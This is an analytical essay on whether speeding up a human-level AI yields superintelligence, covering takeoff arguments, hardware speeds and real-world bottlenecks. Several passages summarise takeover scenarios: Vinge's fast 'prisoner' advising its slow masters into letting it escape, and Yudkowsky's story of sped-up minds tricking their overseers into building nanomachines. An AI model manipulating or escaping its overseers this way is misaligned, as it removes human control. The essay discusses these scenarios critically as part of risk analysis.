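# Can a human-level AI become a god-like superintelligence by being sped up?

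## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

The argument from speed is that an AI as able as a person could be turned into a mind far beyond humanity by running it faster. Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, so it seems that engineers could run such an AI thousands or millions of times faster than a human thinks. Many writers on AI have concluded that this would produce a mind far beyond ours, and that it might happen very soon after the first human-level AI is built.

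The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the standard picture of such a mind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. At 10,000 times the speed of the original, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right. Eight hours of reading divided by 10,000 is about three seconds, and a million eight-hour working days come to roughly 900 years of thinking without a break. Counted in ordinary working years of 2,000 hours, the million-fold mind does about 4,000 years of work in a day, so Bostrom's figure is conservative. He adds that a dropped teacup would seem to the 10,000-fold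 mind to drift towards the carpet for several hours. That is somewhat too long, since a cup falls a metre in under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter at that speed.

The speedup determines how much thinking a human-level AI does in a given time. Whether a thousand years of human thinking done in a day would amount to a superhuman intellect, or just to a great deal of human thinking, is a separate question.

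### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the three forms

Human-level AI, or AGI (for "artificial general intelligence"), means an AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a capable human can, about as well. In practice, an AI that matched humans at its weakest task would probably be well ahead of them at many others, since computers already beat people at arithmetic and chess. Only a brain emulation would match a human in everything except speed. The argument from speed is therefore simplest for emulations, but the AI systems that companies now build are not emulations.

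Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He has used a similar notion since *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he also considered how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. That transition is now called takeoff, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it takes. In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries.

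Chapter 3 of the book splits superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates different ways of being better with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several factors of ten. Bostrom's examples are emulations that run 10,000 and a million times faster than a human brain. The definition doesn't require the system to have any idea that a human could not have had.

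A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. Bostrom thinks this form is less clear-cut in theory but more familiar in practice, because firms, academic communities and whole countries already solve problems that no member could solve alone. Existing organisations still fall well short of the definition. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone at once because the job breaks into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees can write an operating system in a minute. Adding people can help less than adding speed. In an example from the guide *Superintelligence 5*, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner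 than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do, but mentions as a possible counterexample that groups often combine people with different knowledge and approaches.

Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom explains the idea through the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee with more time would still not hold a conversation about next year's harvest. This definition is the vaguest of the three, and nobody has a unit for measuring quality. It is much less obvious what "ten times better" would mean for a mind than what "ten times faster" would mean.

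Bostrom calls all three "superintelligence", which can mislead. If any very fast human-like mind counts as superintelligent, then a human-level AI becomes superintelligent by definition when it is sped up enough, but this doesn't show what the fast mind could accomplish.

### Good's machine and Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity

The idea that machines would improve on themselves is older than the emphasis on speed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.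 He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is already far above human level, and his paper covers how to get there from a human-level machine in a single sentence. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no argument for the factor of two, and the dispute about takeoff is largely about whether that guess was anywhere near right.

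Good also did not expect speed alone to produce an ultraintelligent machine. He foresaw computers with a pulse rate about a million times that of the brain, the same factor Bostrom later used. But the brain has billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections and all working in parallel, so he judged that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" as well. He allowed that a machine with reliable parts might manage with less parallelism, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity on redundancy.

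The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made speed prominent in the argument. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that this intelligence would create still more intelligent entities on an even shorter time scale. The essay also discusses a proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler to confine such minds and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house whose masters think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, would surely think of "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

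Vinge calls this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He uses "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind run at very high speed, and doubts that it would ever arrive at a human insight. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence uses the weak model, and thinks the strong one is a better guide to what will come.

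He also doubted that a weakly superhuman mind would last long. He wrote that it would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and three weeks at a million-fold speed is more than 50,000 years of experience. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a mind which stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million-fold speed, a few thousand years pass in a day or two. There is no evidence either way, since no one has lived that long, but if he is right, a mind that is merely fast has a short useful life in outside time unless its capacity also grows.

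Vinge is less consistent on speed than his two terms suggest. His main analogy for the coming change is the step from natural selection to human thought. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. He says that machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. But human thought is faster than natural selection because it searches for answers in a different way. The analogy therefore supports the value of new methods of thinking more than that of running an old method faster.

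### Two versions of the argument

People who argue from speed may have either of two arguments in mind, and a good objection to one can leave the other untouched. In the direct version, speed is enough:

1. Researchers will build a human-level AI.
2. They will be able to run it, otherwise unchanged, thousands or millions of times faster than a human thinks.
3. A mind that does what a human mind does, thousands or millions of times faster, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
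4. So human-level AI becomes superintelligence as soon as it runs fast enough.

Premise 2 concerns hardware and how AI systems work. Premise 3 raises a philosophical problem because "performance" can mean two things. If it means work done per hour, the premise is almost trivially true, and a fast mind outperforms any human at any purely mental task with a deadline. If it means the range of problems a mind can solve given unlimited time, the premise needs a separate argument. A person who cannot prove a theorem in one lifetime might prove it in a thousand, or might spend all that time repeating the same failed approaches.

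In the indirect version, speed matters because of what fast minds could build:

1. Researchers will build a human-level AI.
2. Improving AI is intellectual work, so a human-level AI can do it.
3. A human-level AI running much faster than a person would do that work much faster.
4. The work would produce AI that thinks better, as well as faster.
5. Each improved AI could make further improvements, at a pace that does not die away short of superintelligence.
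6. So superintelligence follows human-level AI after a short series of such improvements.

Researchers call the repeated loop in premise 5 recursive self-improvement. A defender of this version can accept everything Vinge says about the dog, because the fast mind only has to be a competent AI researcher, and its successors can develop the new kinds of thinking. But this version depends on extra premises about how research actually proceeds. Thinking faster shortens a project only to the extent that thinking is what holds it up, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Takeoff in this version also takes time, whereas in the direct version the whole change could consist of moving the same program to faster machines.

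The indirect version depends less on speed than the argument's name implies. A laboratory that could run a hundred thousand copies of a human-level researcher at ordinary human speed would have much of what premise 3 is meant to supply. Exactly how much depends on how well research can be divided among copies working at the same time.

Good uses the indirect version, but he starts from a machine that has already passed the human level. Vinge uses both versions. His example of a prisoner who outthinks slow masters is the direct version, applied only to escaping, and his forecast of ever more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales is the indirect one.

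In chapter 3, Bostrom claims that the three forms of superintelligence are equivalent in a practically relevant sense because any one form could in time develop the other two, which he calls indirect reach. This is already a claim about what fast minds would build, though his examples of the fast emulation in the same chapter can easily be mistaken for the direct version. He makes the case for a fast takeoff in chapter 4, on what he calls the kinetics of an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives the chapter's question as "how fast a human-level artificial intelligence might become superintelligent". Bostrom answers by weighing the effort that goes into improving a system against its recalcitrance, his word for how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. A faster mind adds to the effort but does not by itself lower the recalcitrance.

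The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on both versions, for different purposes. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), he uses the direct version to argue that a mind could be dangerous through speed alone, even if it started out with only slow human helpers to act for it. His example is a human mind accelerated a million times, which would live through a subjective year in about 31 seconds. In the same paper, he explains why an AI might grow in intelligence very quickly by giving Good's reason, which is that an AI that improves its own design gets better at improving it. His longer treatment, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), is about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, which is premise 5. His early essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) comes closest to combining the two versions. It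 describes minds that repeatedly double their speed, and because they are faster each time, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

### Three levels of "god-like"

Writers on this subject often use words such as "god-like" with little indication of how much power they mean. Vinge imagines a willing servant with a thousand times a person's capabilities, and two sentences later describes a universe "filled with benevolent gods". "God-like" can refer to at least three widely separated levels of ability.

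At the lowest level of superintelligence, an AI clearly outperforms the most capable person in nearly every field. Good's definition describes this level, because it compares the machine with any one person. At the next level, an AI is more capable than all of humanity together, with our institutions, division of labour and accumulated expertise. Bostrom's collective superintelligence belongs here, because it must outperform every existing cognitive system, and he is willing to count humankind as a whole as one such system. At the highest level, an AI performs about as well as physics and mathematics allow any mind to. The ordinary definition of superintelligence requires only the lowest level.

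Even with all its premises granted, the direct version of the argument establishes only one level, superiority over any individual human. A single mind running at a million times human speed does a million years of thinking each calendar year, and no individual could keep up with it on a mental task where time counts. But eight billion people together do eight billion years of thinking, less sleep, so matching humanity in hours would take thousands of such minds. Hours are a crude measure and probably overstate humanity's advantage here, since very few of those eight billion years are spent on research and a single mind has no colleagues to brief. In a specialty with a few thousand researchers, one fast mind could plausibly do more thinking than the entire field, but it would still surpass only one field at a time.

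The step from the second level to the third cannot be taken for granted either. Bostrom defines the threshold for collective superintelligence relative to what humanity can do in the early twenty-first century, and notes that our collective intelligence has grown by very large factors since prehistory. Humanity today is far more capable than the entire human population of the last ice age, but few people would conclude that it is therefore close to the limits of what is possible.

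## How much faster than a human could a machine think?

People who claim that a machine could think millions of times faster than a person usually compare the hardware, a comparison Bostrom also makes in his 2014 book. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. The clock that paces an ordinary computer processor's operations ticks about two billion times a second (2 GHz), or ten million times as often. Signals travel at about 200 million metres a second in electronic circuits and about 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres, a ratio of two million. A machine mind that was faster than a brain by either ratio would be faster even than Bostrom's emulation, which is a million times faster than a brain.

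But these are speeds of components, and a thought takes many component steps. The speed of a machine mind depends on how many steps each thought takes and how many of them must happen one after another.

### From clock ticks to words

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil works out how fast language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can think. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies them by large tables of stored numbers called weights. The layers have to run in order because each needs the previous layer's result. The model can't start the next token until the whole stack has finished, because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

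Erdil's example is the A100, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) made by Nvidia. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With other overheads, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that is large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in sequence in each, so one token takes

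200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which is 50 tokens per second. In those 20 milliseconds, the clock ticks 28 million times and a neuron at its top rate fires four times. Erdil calls the resulting speed "not too far from human reading speed", though it is closer to nine times that.

The weakest number in this calculation is the 100 microseconds, which is how long a multiplication takes when it uses the chip efficiently. A multiplication can be much faster if efficiency doesn't matter. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would allow about 1,100 tokens per second, although a large model could not reach this speed on an A100 because loading its weights from memory takes too long. So Erdil's 50 tokens per second was a limit on how fast a model could be served economically. By August 2026, OpenAI was offering one of its best models at up to 15 times that rate, on different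 hardware.

One reader pointed out in the comments on Erdil's post that a neuron's firing rate isn't a speed of thought either. Another commenter estimated that a person who reacts within 300 milliseconds has time for fewer than 200 neural steps in a row. The brain needs so few steps because it works in parallel, as Good stressed. An AI chip takes far more steps and spends many of them moving data.

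Engineers can't simply raise a chip's clock speed, because faster switching produces more heat. Intel sold a 3 GHz processor in 2002, and even the fastest desktop chips now run at only about twice that speed. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* gives this stagnation as a reason to doubt that machine minds will ever be very fast. Specialised AI chips are already hard to cool. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, describe a chip made by the company Cerebras that is as large as a dinner plate, draws 25 kilowatts and needs about 100 litres of cooling water a minute.

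### One fast stream or many slow ones

Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought runs. Throughput is the total work a system does per second across all its chains. The limit of 50 tokens per second applies only to serial speed, since a GPU can generate tokens for many users during the 20 milliseconds each token takes.

Serving many users at once makes each user's stream slower, but it makes better use of limited memory speed. An ordinary GPU keeps a model's weights on separate memory chips and has to move them to the processor again for every token (Cerebras, 2026). If the weights take up 100 billion bytes and the memory delivers 5 trillion bytes a second, no stream can run faster than 50 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. But once some weights have arrived, the processor can use them for many users' tokens before it fetches the next ones, so companies process users in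 batches. A bigger batch produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token because there is more arithmetic to do and more conversation history to read.

Xie and colleagues compare the choice between cheaper and faster service to one between a bus and a Ferrari. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 and promised 2.5 times the speed. When Xie and colleagues measured it, the fast mode had slowed to about 70 tokens per second, or about 1.75 times the standard mode's 40.

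Buying more chips increases throughput much more reliably than serial speed. If engineers split a model across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange results after every layer, and Cerebras notes that beyond some point an extra chip makes a single response slower. Running a thousand copies of an AI at ordinary speed is therefore much easier than running one copy a thousand times faster. This is a much bigger problem for the direct version of the argument from speed, which depends on the fast copy, than for the indirect version.

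Erdil thinks throughput is the better way to compare machines with people. He puts the brain at the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as one H100 (the successor to the A100). A leading model in 2024 needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so that much arithmetic could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, however, and one commenter objected that simulating a brain may take far more arithmetic than matching its results. Throughput also doesn't measure how long a single line of reasoning takes, which is what matters for speed superintelligence.

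### Speed competes with quality

Larger models are usually more capable, but they run more slowly because they have more weights to move and multiply. When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, Willison (2024) reported 1,800 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion weights and 450 for one with 70 billion, on the same type of chip.

Models also do better when they reason at length before answering, which takes longer even at the same token rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports independent measurements for each. The model wrote 45 to 49 tokens per second at every setting. On the lowest, it took 3.1 minutes per test task and scored 43. On the second highest, it took 9.4 minutes and scored 55. The highest setting roughly doubled the time, to 19.2 minutes, but raised the score by only two points,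 to 57.

Developers can therefore use faster hardware to give quicker answers, run a larger model or allow longer reasoning. Erdil's figure from January 2024 is still about right for Astra's standard service, which suggests that developers have used most of their gains to improve quality and cut costs. Better training can ease the trade-off. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* to get better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. A model that needs half the tokens finishes in half the time on the same chip.

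### The fastest systems of 2026

Companies now sell serial speed. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. That is almost four tokens for each spike of a neuron firing at its top rate. Cerebras says the model is otherwise unchanged, with the same weights at the same precision. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Astra also has a fast mode, which runs on Nvidia chips at up to eight times the standard rate, or roughly 400 tokens per second.

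Other models run even faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that uses only a small part of its trillion weights for each token. Cerebras (2026) claims that its newest machine, the CS-4, runs GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, at more than 4,400 tokens per second. The chip company Taalas claims more than 17,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 whose weights it has built into the circuits of a single chip.

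The table converts these rates into multiples of human speed, assuming three quarters of an English word per token, 150 words a minute for speech, and one word a second for fast typing.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of fast typing | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | about 50 | 15 | 38 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 560 | OpenAI |
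| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 | 740 | Artificial Analysis, in VentureBeat |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | over 4,400 | 1,300 | 3,300 | Cerebras |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | over 17,000 | 5,100 | 13,000 | Taalas |

These multiples compare output speed, not thinking speed. People don't think at the rate they talk or type, and nobody knows how many tokens a human thought corresponds to. Tokens from different models aren't equally useful either. The 8-billion-weight model in the last row writes hundreds of times faster than Astra, but there are many problems it would never solve at any speed. Erdil remarks that if we ignore quality, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

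The time a system takes to finish a whole task is more informative. Cerebras compared Sol's fast and standard versions on professional tasks where their answers were of similar quality, and the fast version finished 5.6 times faster. On difficult exam questions, where generating text takes most of the time, it finished 6.9 times faster. Both gains are well below the 14-fold gain in peak token rate. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives a figure of about 100 times faster than people for certain professional tasks, based on early results from a test OpenAI designed. That figure excludes the time people spend checking and correcting the work.

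### How much further the hardware could go

The obvious next step is to build a large model's weights into the circuits of chips, as Taalas did with a small model, so that the weights never have to travel from memory. *Taalas HC1*, an article on the chip, cites a simulation in which a group of such chips runs DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens per second per user. That is about 3,600 times the speed of speech. Nobody has built this system, and each major new model would need new chips.

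*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay, lists many other ways to speed up a model, such as compressing its written reasoning, pruning parts that contribute little, and running chips at much higher clock rates in a pool of coolant. It estimates that all of these together could cut the time for one programming task, which took a 70-billion-weight model 1.5 seconds, to about 10 milliseconds, a further factor of 150. This is an informed guess, since no one has combined these methods, and several of them shrink the model, which could make it worse.

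Memory is the main obstacle for large models. The fast memory beside the processor has almost stopped shrinking, and Xie and colleagues point out that Cerebras fit only 44 gigabytes on its third chip, up from 40 on its second. A large model has to span many chips, and passing data from one to the next adds a delay. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues thought this would make large models hard to serve economically. Three months later, OpenAI announced its fast version of Sol, though only for a select group of customers.

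A million-fold speedup would require a very different machine. An engineer who works on AI chips described one in a comment on Erdil's post. Every weight has its own multiplier circuit, so no weights have to be fetched from memory and a whole layer takes about one clock tick. The engineer calculated that an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so GPT-3.5, at an assumed 175 billion weights, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon, or roughly 300 square metres. If the brain takes one or two thousand steps a second, this machine would be one to two million times faster.

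Several of these assumptions are generous. The calculation uses Nvidia's headline figure for the H100, which assumes that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. Without that assumption, the area doubles. The engineer later allowed ten ticks per layer instead of one, which required a clock of 6 to 10 GHz to keep the million-fold speedup. At the H100's real clock rate, the same numbers give a speedup of about 280,000-fold.

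GPT-3.5 was also far from human-level. Erdil considered a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, closer to the number of connections in a brain, and found that it would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a clock synchronising the whole chip could not tick more than about 300,000 times a second, only 300 times the brain's rate. The engineer answered that the AI would run on thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock. This keeps all the chips busy, but a single thought still has to pass through all of them in turn, so it increases throughput more than the speed of each thought.

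The Taalas chip works without a full multiplier for every weight. The engineer's method would need about 14,000 chips to hold the model's 8 billion weights, but Taalas fitted them on one. In exchange, the chip runs much more slowly than the engineer's design would. It takes nearly two microseconds to run each of the model's 32 layers, about 500 times faster than a neural step of one millisecond.

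Premise 2 of the direct argument is that a human-level AI could run "thousands or millions" of times faster than a person. Developers have shown models near the frontier producing output at a few hundred times the speed of speech, and small models at thousands of times. It looks plausible that engineers could get a large model to thousands of times too. A speedup of a million times breaks no known law of physics, but the only design for it considered here is a rough sketch. The engineer who drew it didn't expect anyone to build it, because the same chips and power would earn more money running many slower streams at once.

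## What a fast mind can do in a slow world

The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol sped up whole tasks much less than it sped up writing, because each task also contained steps that faster writing did not shorten. A mind that works on the world outside its computer also faces steps such as growing cells, building machines and waiting for people to reply, which take the same time however fast the mind runs.

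### Speeding up the mind, its surroundings, or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter analyses what happens when only part of a system speeds up. Suppose an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, and its environment speed up by the same factor, as when engineers move a simulated society, with its people, weather and clocks, to a faster computer. The inhabitants notice nothing, because the same number of thoughts still fits between one event and the next. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down, but its people would look no stupider.

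If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision, which Hutter compares to having slow colleagues who start answering promptly. But the agent also puts less thought into each decision.

The argument from speed is about the opposite case, in which only the agent speeds up, so it has more time to think about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The shortage of information could be severe. If a mind running at a million times human speed asks a person a question and hears the answer ten seconds later, the wait feels like almost four months. Waiting a day for a cell culture to grow feels like about 2,700 years. At a hundred times human speed, the same waits feel like 17 minutes and 100 days.

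Better sensors would only partly help. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), points out that a sensor that takes readings more often collects less light or sound each time, so random noise makes up more of each reading. Large machines also respond slowly to commands, and the faster a mind thinks, the longer the wait is in its own time.

Hutter concludes that a speed explosion, a very rapid growth in computing power, need not be an intelligence explosion. One of his examples is a world consisting only of games of noughts and crosses. The perfect strategy is easy to learn, and a player who has learned it can get faster but not better. Extra computing power also helps only if the agent's decision-making method uses it well. Hutter still thinks speed and intelligence are somewhat related. Many AI programs give better answers when they run for longer, and the real world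 is much richer than noughts and crosses.

He also argues that perhaps nobody would perceive an intelligence explosion, because people inside a uniformly accelerated world would feel no change and people outside would soon see only incomprehensible noise. This reason is weaker, since a simulated society that did a century of mathematics in one afternoon would have the theorems even if its mathematicians never noticed the speedup.

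### Amdahl's law

How much a faster mind shortens a project depends on how much of the project is thinking. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how far extra processors can speed up a program, gives the relationship:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, p is 0.9. When the thinking runs a million times faster, it takes about five minutes, but the waiting still takes a year. The whole project is then just under ten times faster, and no increase in thinking speed could make it more than ten times faster.

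| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up from a mind 100 times faster | Speed-up from a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 999 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

A mind sped up a hundredfold would finish the ten-year project in about 13 months, and speeding it up a millionfold would save only another 33 days. So whether engineers could reach million-fold speeds matters a great deal for pure thought but hardly at all for most other work.

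The same formula fits the results for Sol. If writing 14 times faster makes a task 5.6 times faster, then writing took up about 88% of the original time. Even infinitely fast writing would have made those tasks less than nine times faster.

Sandberg describes the limit as a critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra workers can't shorten this chain, because they can only take over steps that don't depend on each other. A faster mind can finish the chain sooner, but only by speeding up the steps that consist of thinking.

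### What different kinds of work wait for

Proving theorems comes closest to pure thinking. A mathematician needs no new data, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. A mind sped up a million times could do a hundred years of work on a proof in less than an hour, though it might still not find one.

Writing software is also mostly thinking, but someone then has to run the program. Sandberg notes that the rarer a fault is, the longer it takes to find. If it appears about once a month in normal use, one tester will need about a month to see it, though thirty testers might see it in a day. When a program deals with people or machinery, testing can go only as fast as they do. AI research is largely software work, but researchers also have to wait for training runs.

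Medicine involves much more waiting. Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he became the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals can take months, and trials on people often take years. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, which was unusually fast. Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough, but more thinking could not have reduced it to an afternoon.

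Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test. Amodei doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, because accelerators produce too little data to show which theory is right. Faster thinkers could design a bigger accelerator sooner, but workers would still have to dig the tunnel.

In politics, the delay comes from other people. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction. A fast mind could draft a treaty in a second, but ministers would still have to read it and persuade their parliaments, and voters would take years to change their minds. A mind that did not need human consent would escape much of this delay, which is why many people find fast minds frightening.

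### Kelly's "thinkism" and Amodei's five limits

The technology writer Kevin Kelly believes that people who expect a sudden takeoff overlook how long experiments take. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he calls the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Researchers would have to run many more experiments, and experiments on living things take time however fast the researcher thinks.

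In a shorter piece, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that science also takes imagination, experience and perseverance, and that the most persistent researcher sometimes succeeds where the cleverest fails. This objection applies more to cleverness than to speed, because a very fast mind could persevere through thousands of approaches in a morning, though it would still be short of data.

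Some of Kelly's examples have held up better than others. He mocked the idea that an AI might solve protein folding in a few hours and then order custom-made proteins by post. DeepMind's program AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many proteins quickly, work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Computation could replace slow experiments in this case because AlphaFold had learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

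Kelly also goes further than his argument supports when he tells readers not to worry about a technological singularity in their lifetimes. The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that an AI would transform the world overnight, but it doesn't rule out ten-year projects finishing in one year. Kelly himself hopes that AI will make discovery significantly faster.

Amodei tries to estimate how much faster. He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way, extra intelligence stops helping once something else runs short. He lists five things that could hold a highly intelligent system back:

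- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people have their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can plan the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physics is his example.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so unpredictable that much more computing power would barely improve forecasts.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits, governments, and the need to avoid harming people.
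- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Within these limits, Amodei guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Although 1,000 years of progress in ten years is the same average rate as 100 in one, the shorter period is harder because results take time to arrive. A discovery takes several rounds of experiments, each with a minimum length, so very few discoveries could go from start to finish in one year. Ten years allows many rounds, and laboratories can work on a huge number of discoveries at the same time.

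These numbers are guesses, as Amodei says, and he runs a company that sells AI. His best evidence comes from the history of biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If he is right about what caused that delay, more or better thinking could have removed much of it. But he picked CRISPR with hindsight, and nobody knows how many other discoveries could be made from old results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, similarly forecasts a century of progress in a few years, but for technology in general.

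### Can better thinking shorten the wait?

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed. Amodei expects researchers to reduce it, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. One critic of his essay doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes are unavoidable.

The best-known version of this reply is Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008), in which humans stand for an AI and slow-thinking aliens stand for us. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. After about a month and a half, scientists have four million bits of data, which they come to see as a picture of another universe. They study it for ten years before the next picture arrives. By the fifth picture, they know that universe's physics well enough that almost nothing surprises them. The senders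 turn out to be the aliens, who are running the humans' universe as a simulation on their computer. The humans eventually get onto the aliens' internet and trick one of them into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

The story illustrates well how much a civilisation could learn from very little data. But we can learn little from it about speed alone, because the humans in it are also unusually clever and work together for millions of years. Their speed-up is also enormous. Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion times, which is 60,000 times that of the million-fold machine an engineer sketched in the discussion of Erdil's article.

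In the same story, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist who writes as titotal disagrees. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a webcam could never detect it. Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with 160 kg balls and shield it from the wind to measure the attraction between objects. The video would show two apples falling side by side and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against gravity between masses to an observer who doesn't know about the Earth. Each extra frame also adds less information than the one before.

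titotal illustrates the post with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and asks readers how an AI might deduce relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Yudkowsky could answer that he only expected relativity to be one hypothesis among several. Even so, the AI would need other observations to find out which hypothesis was true.

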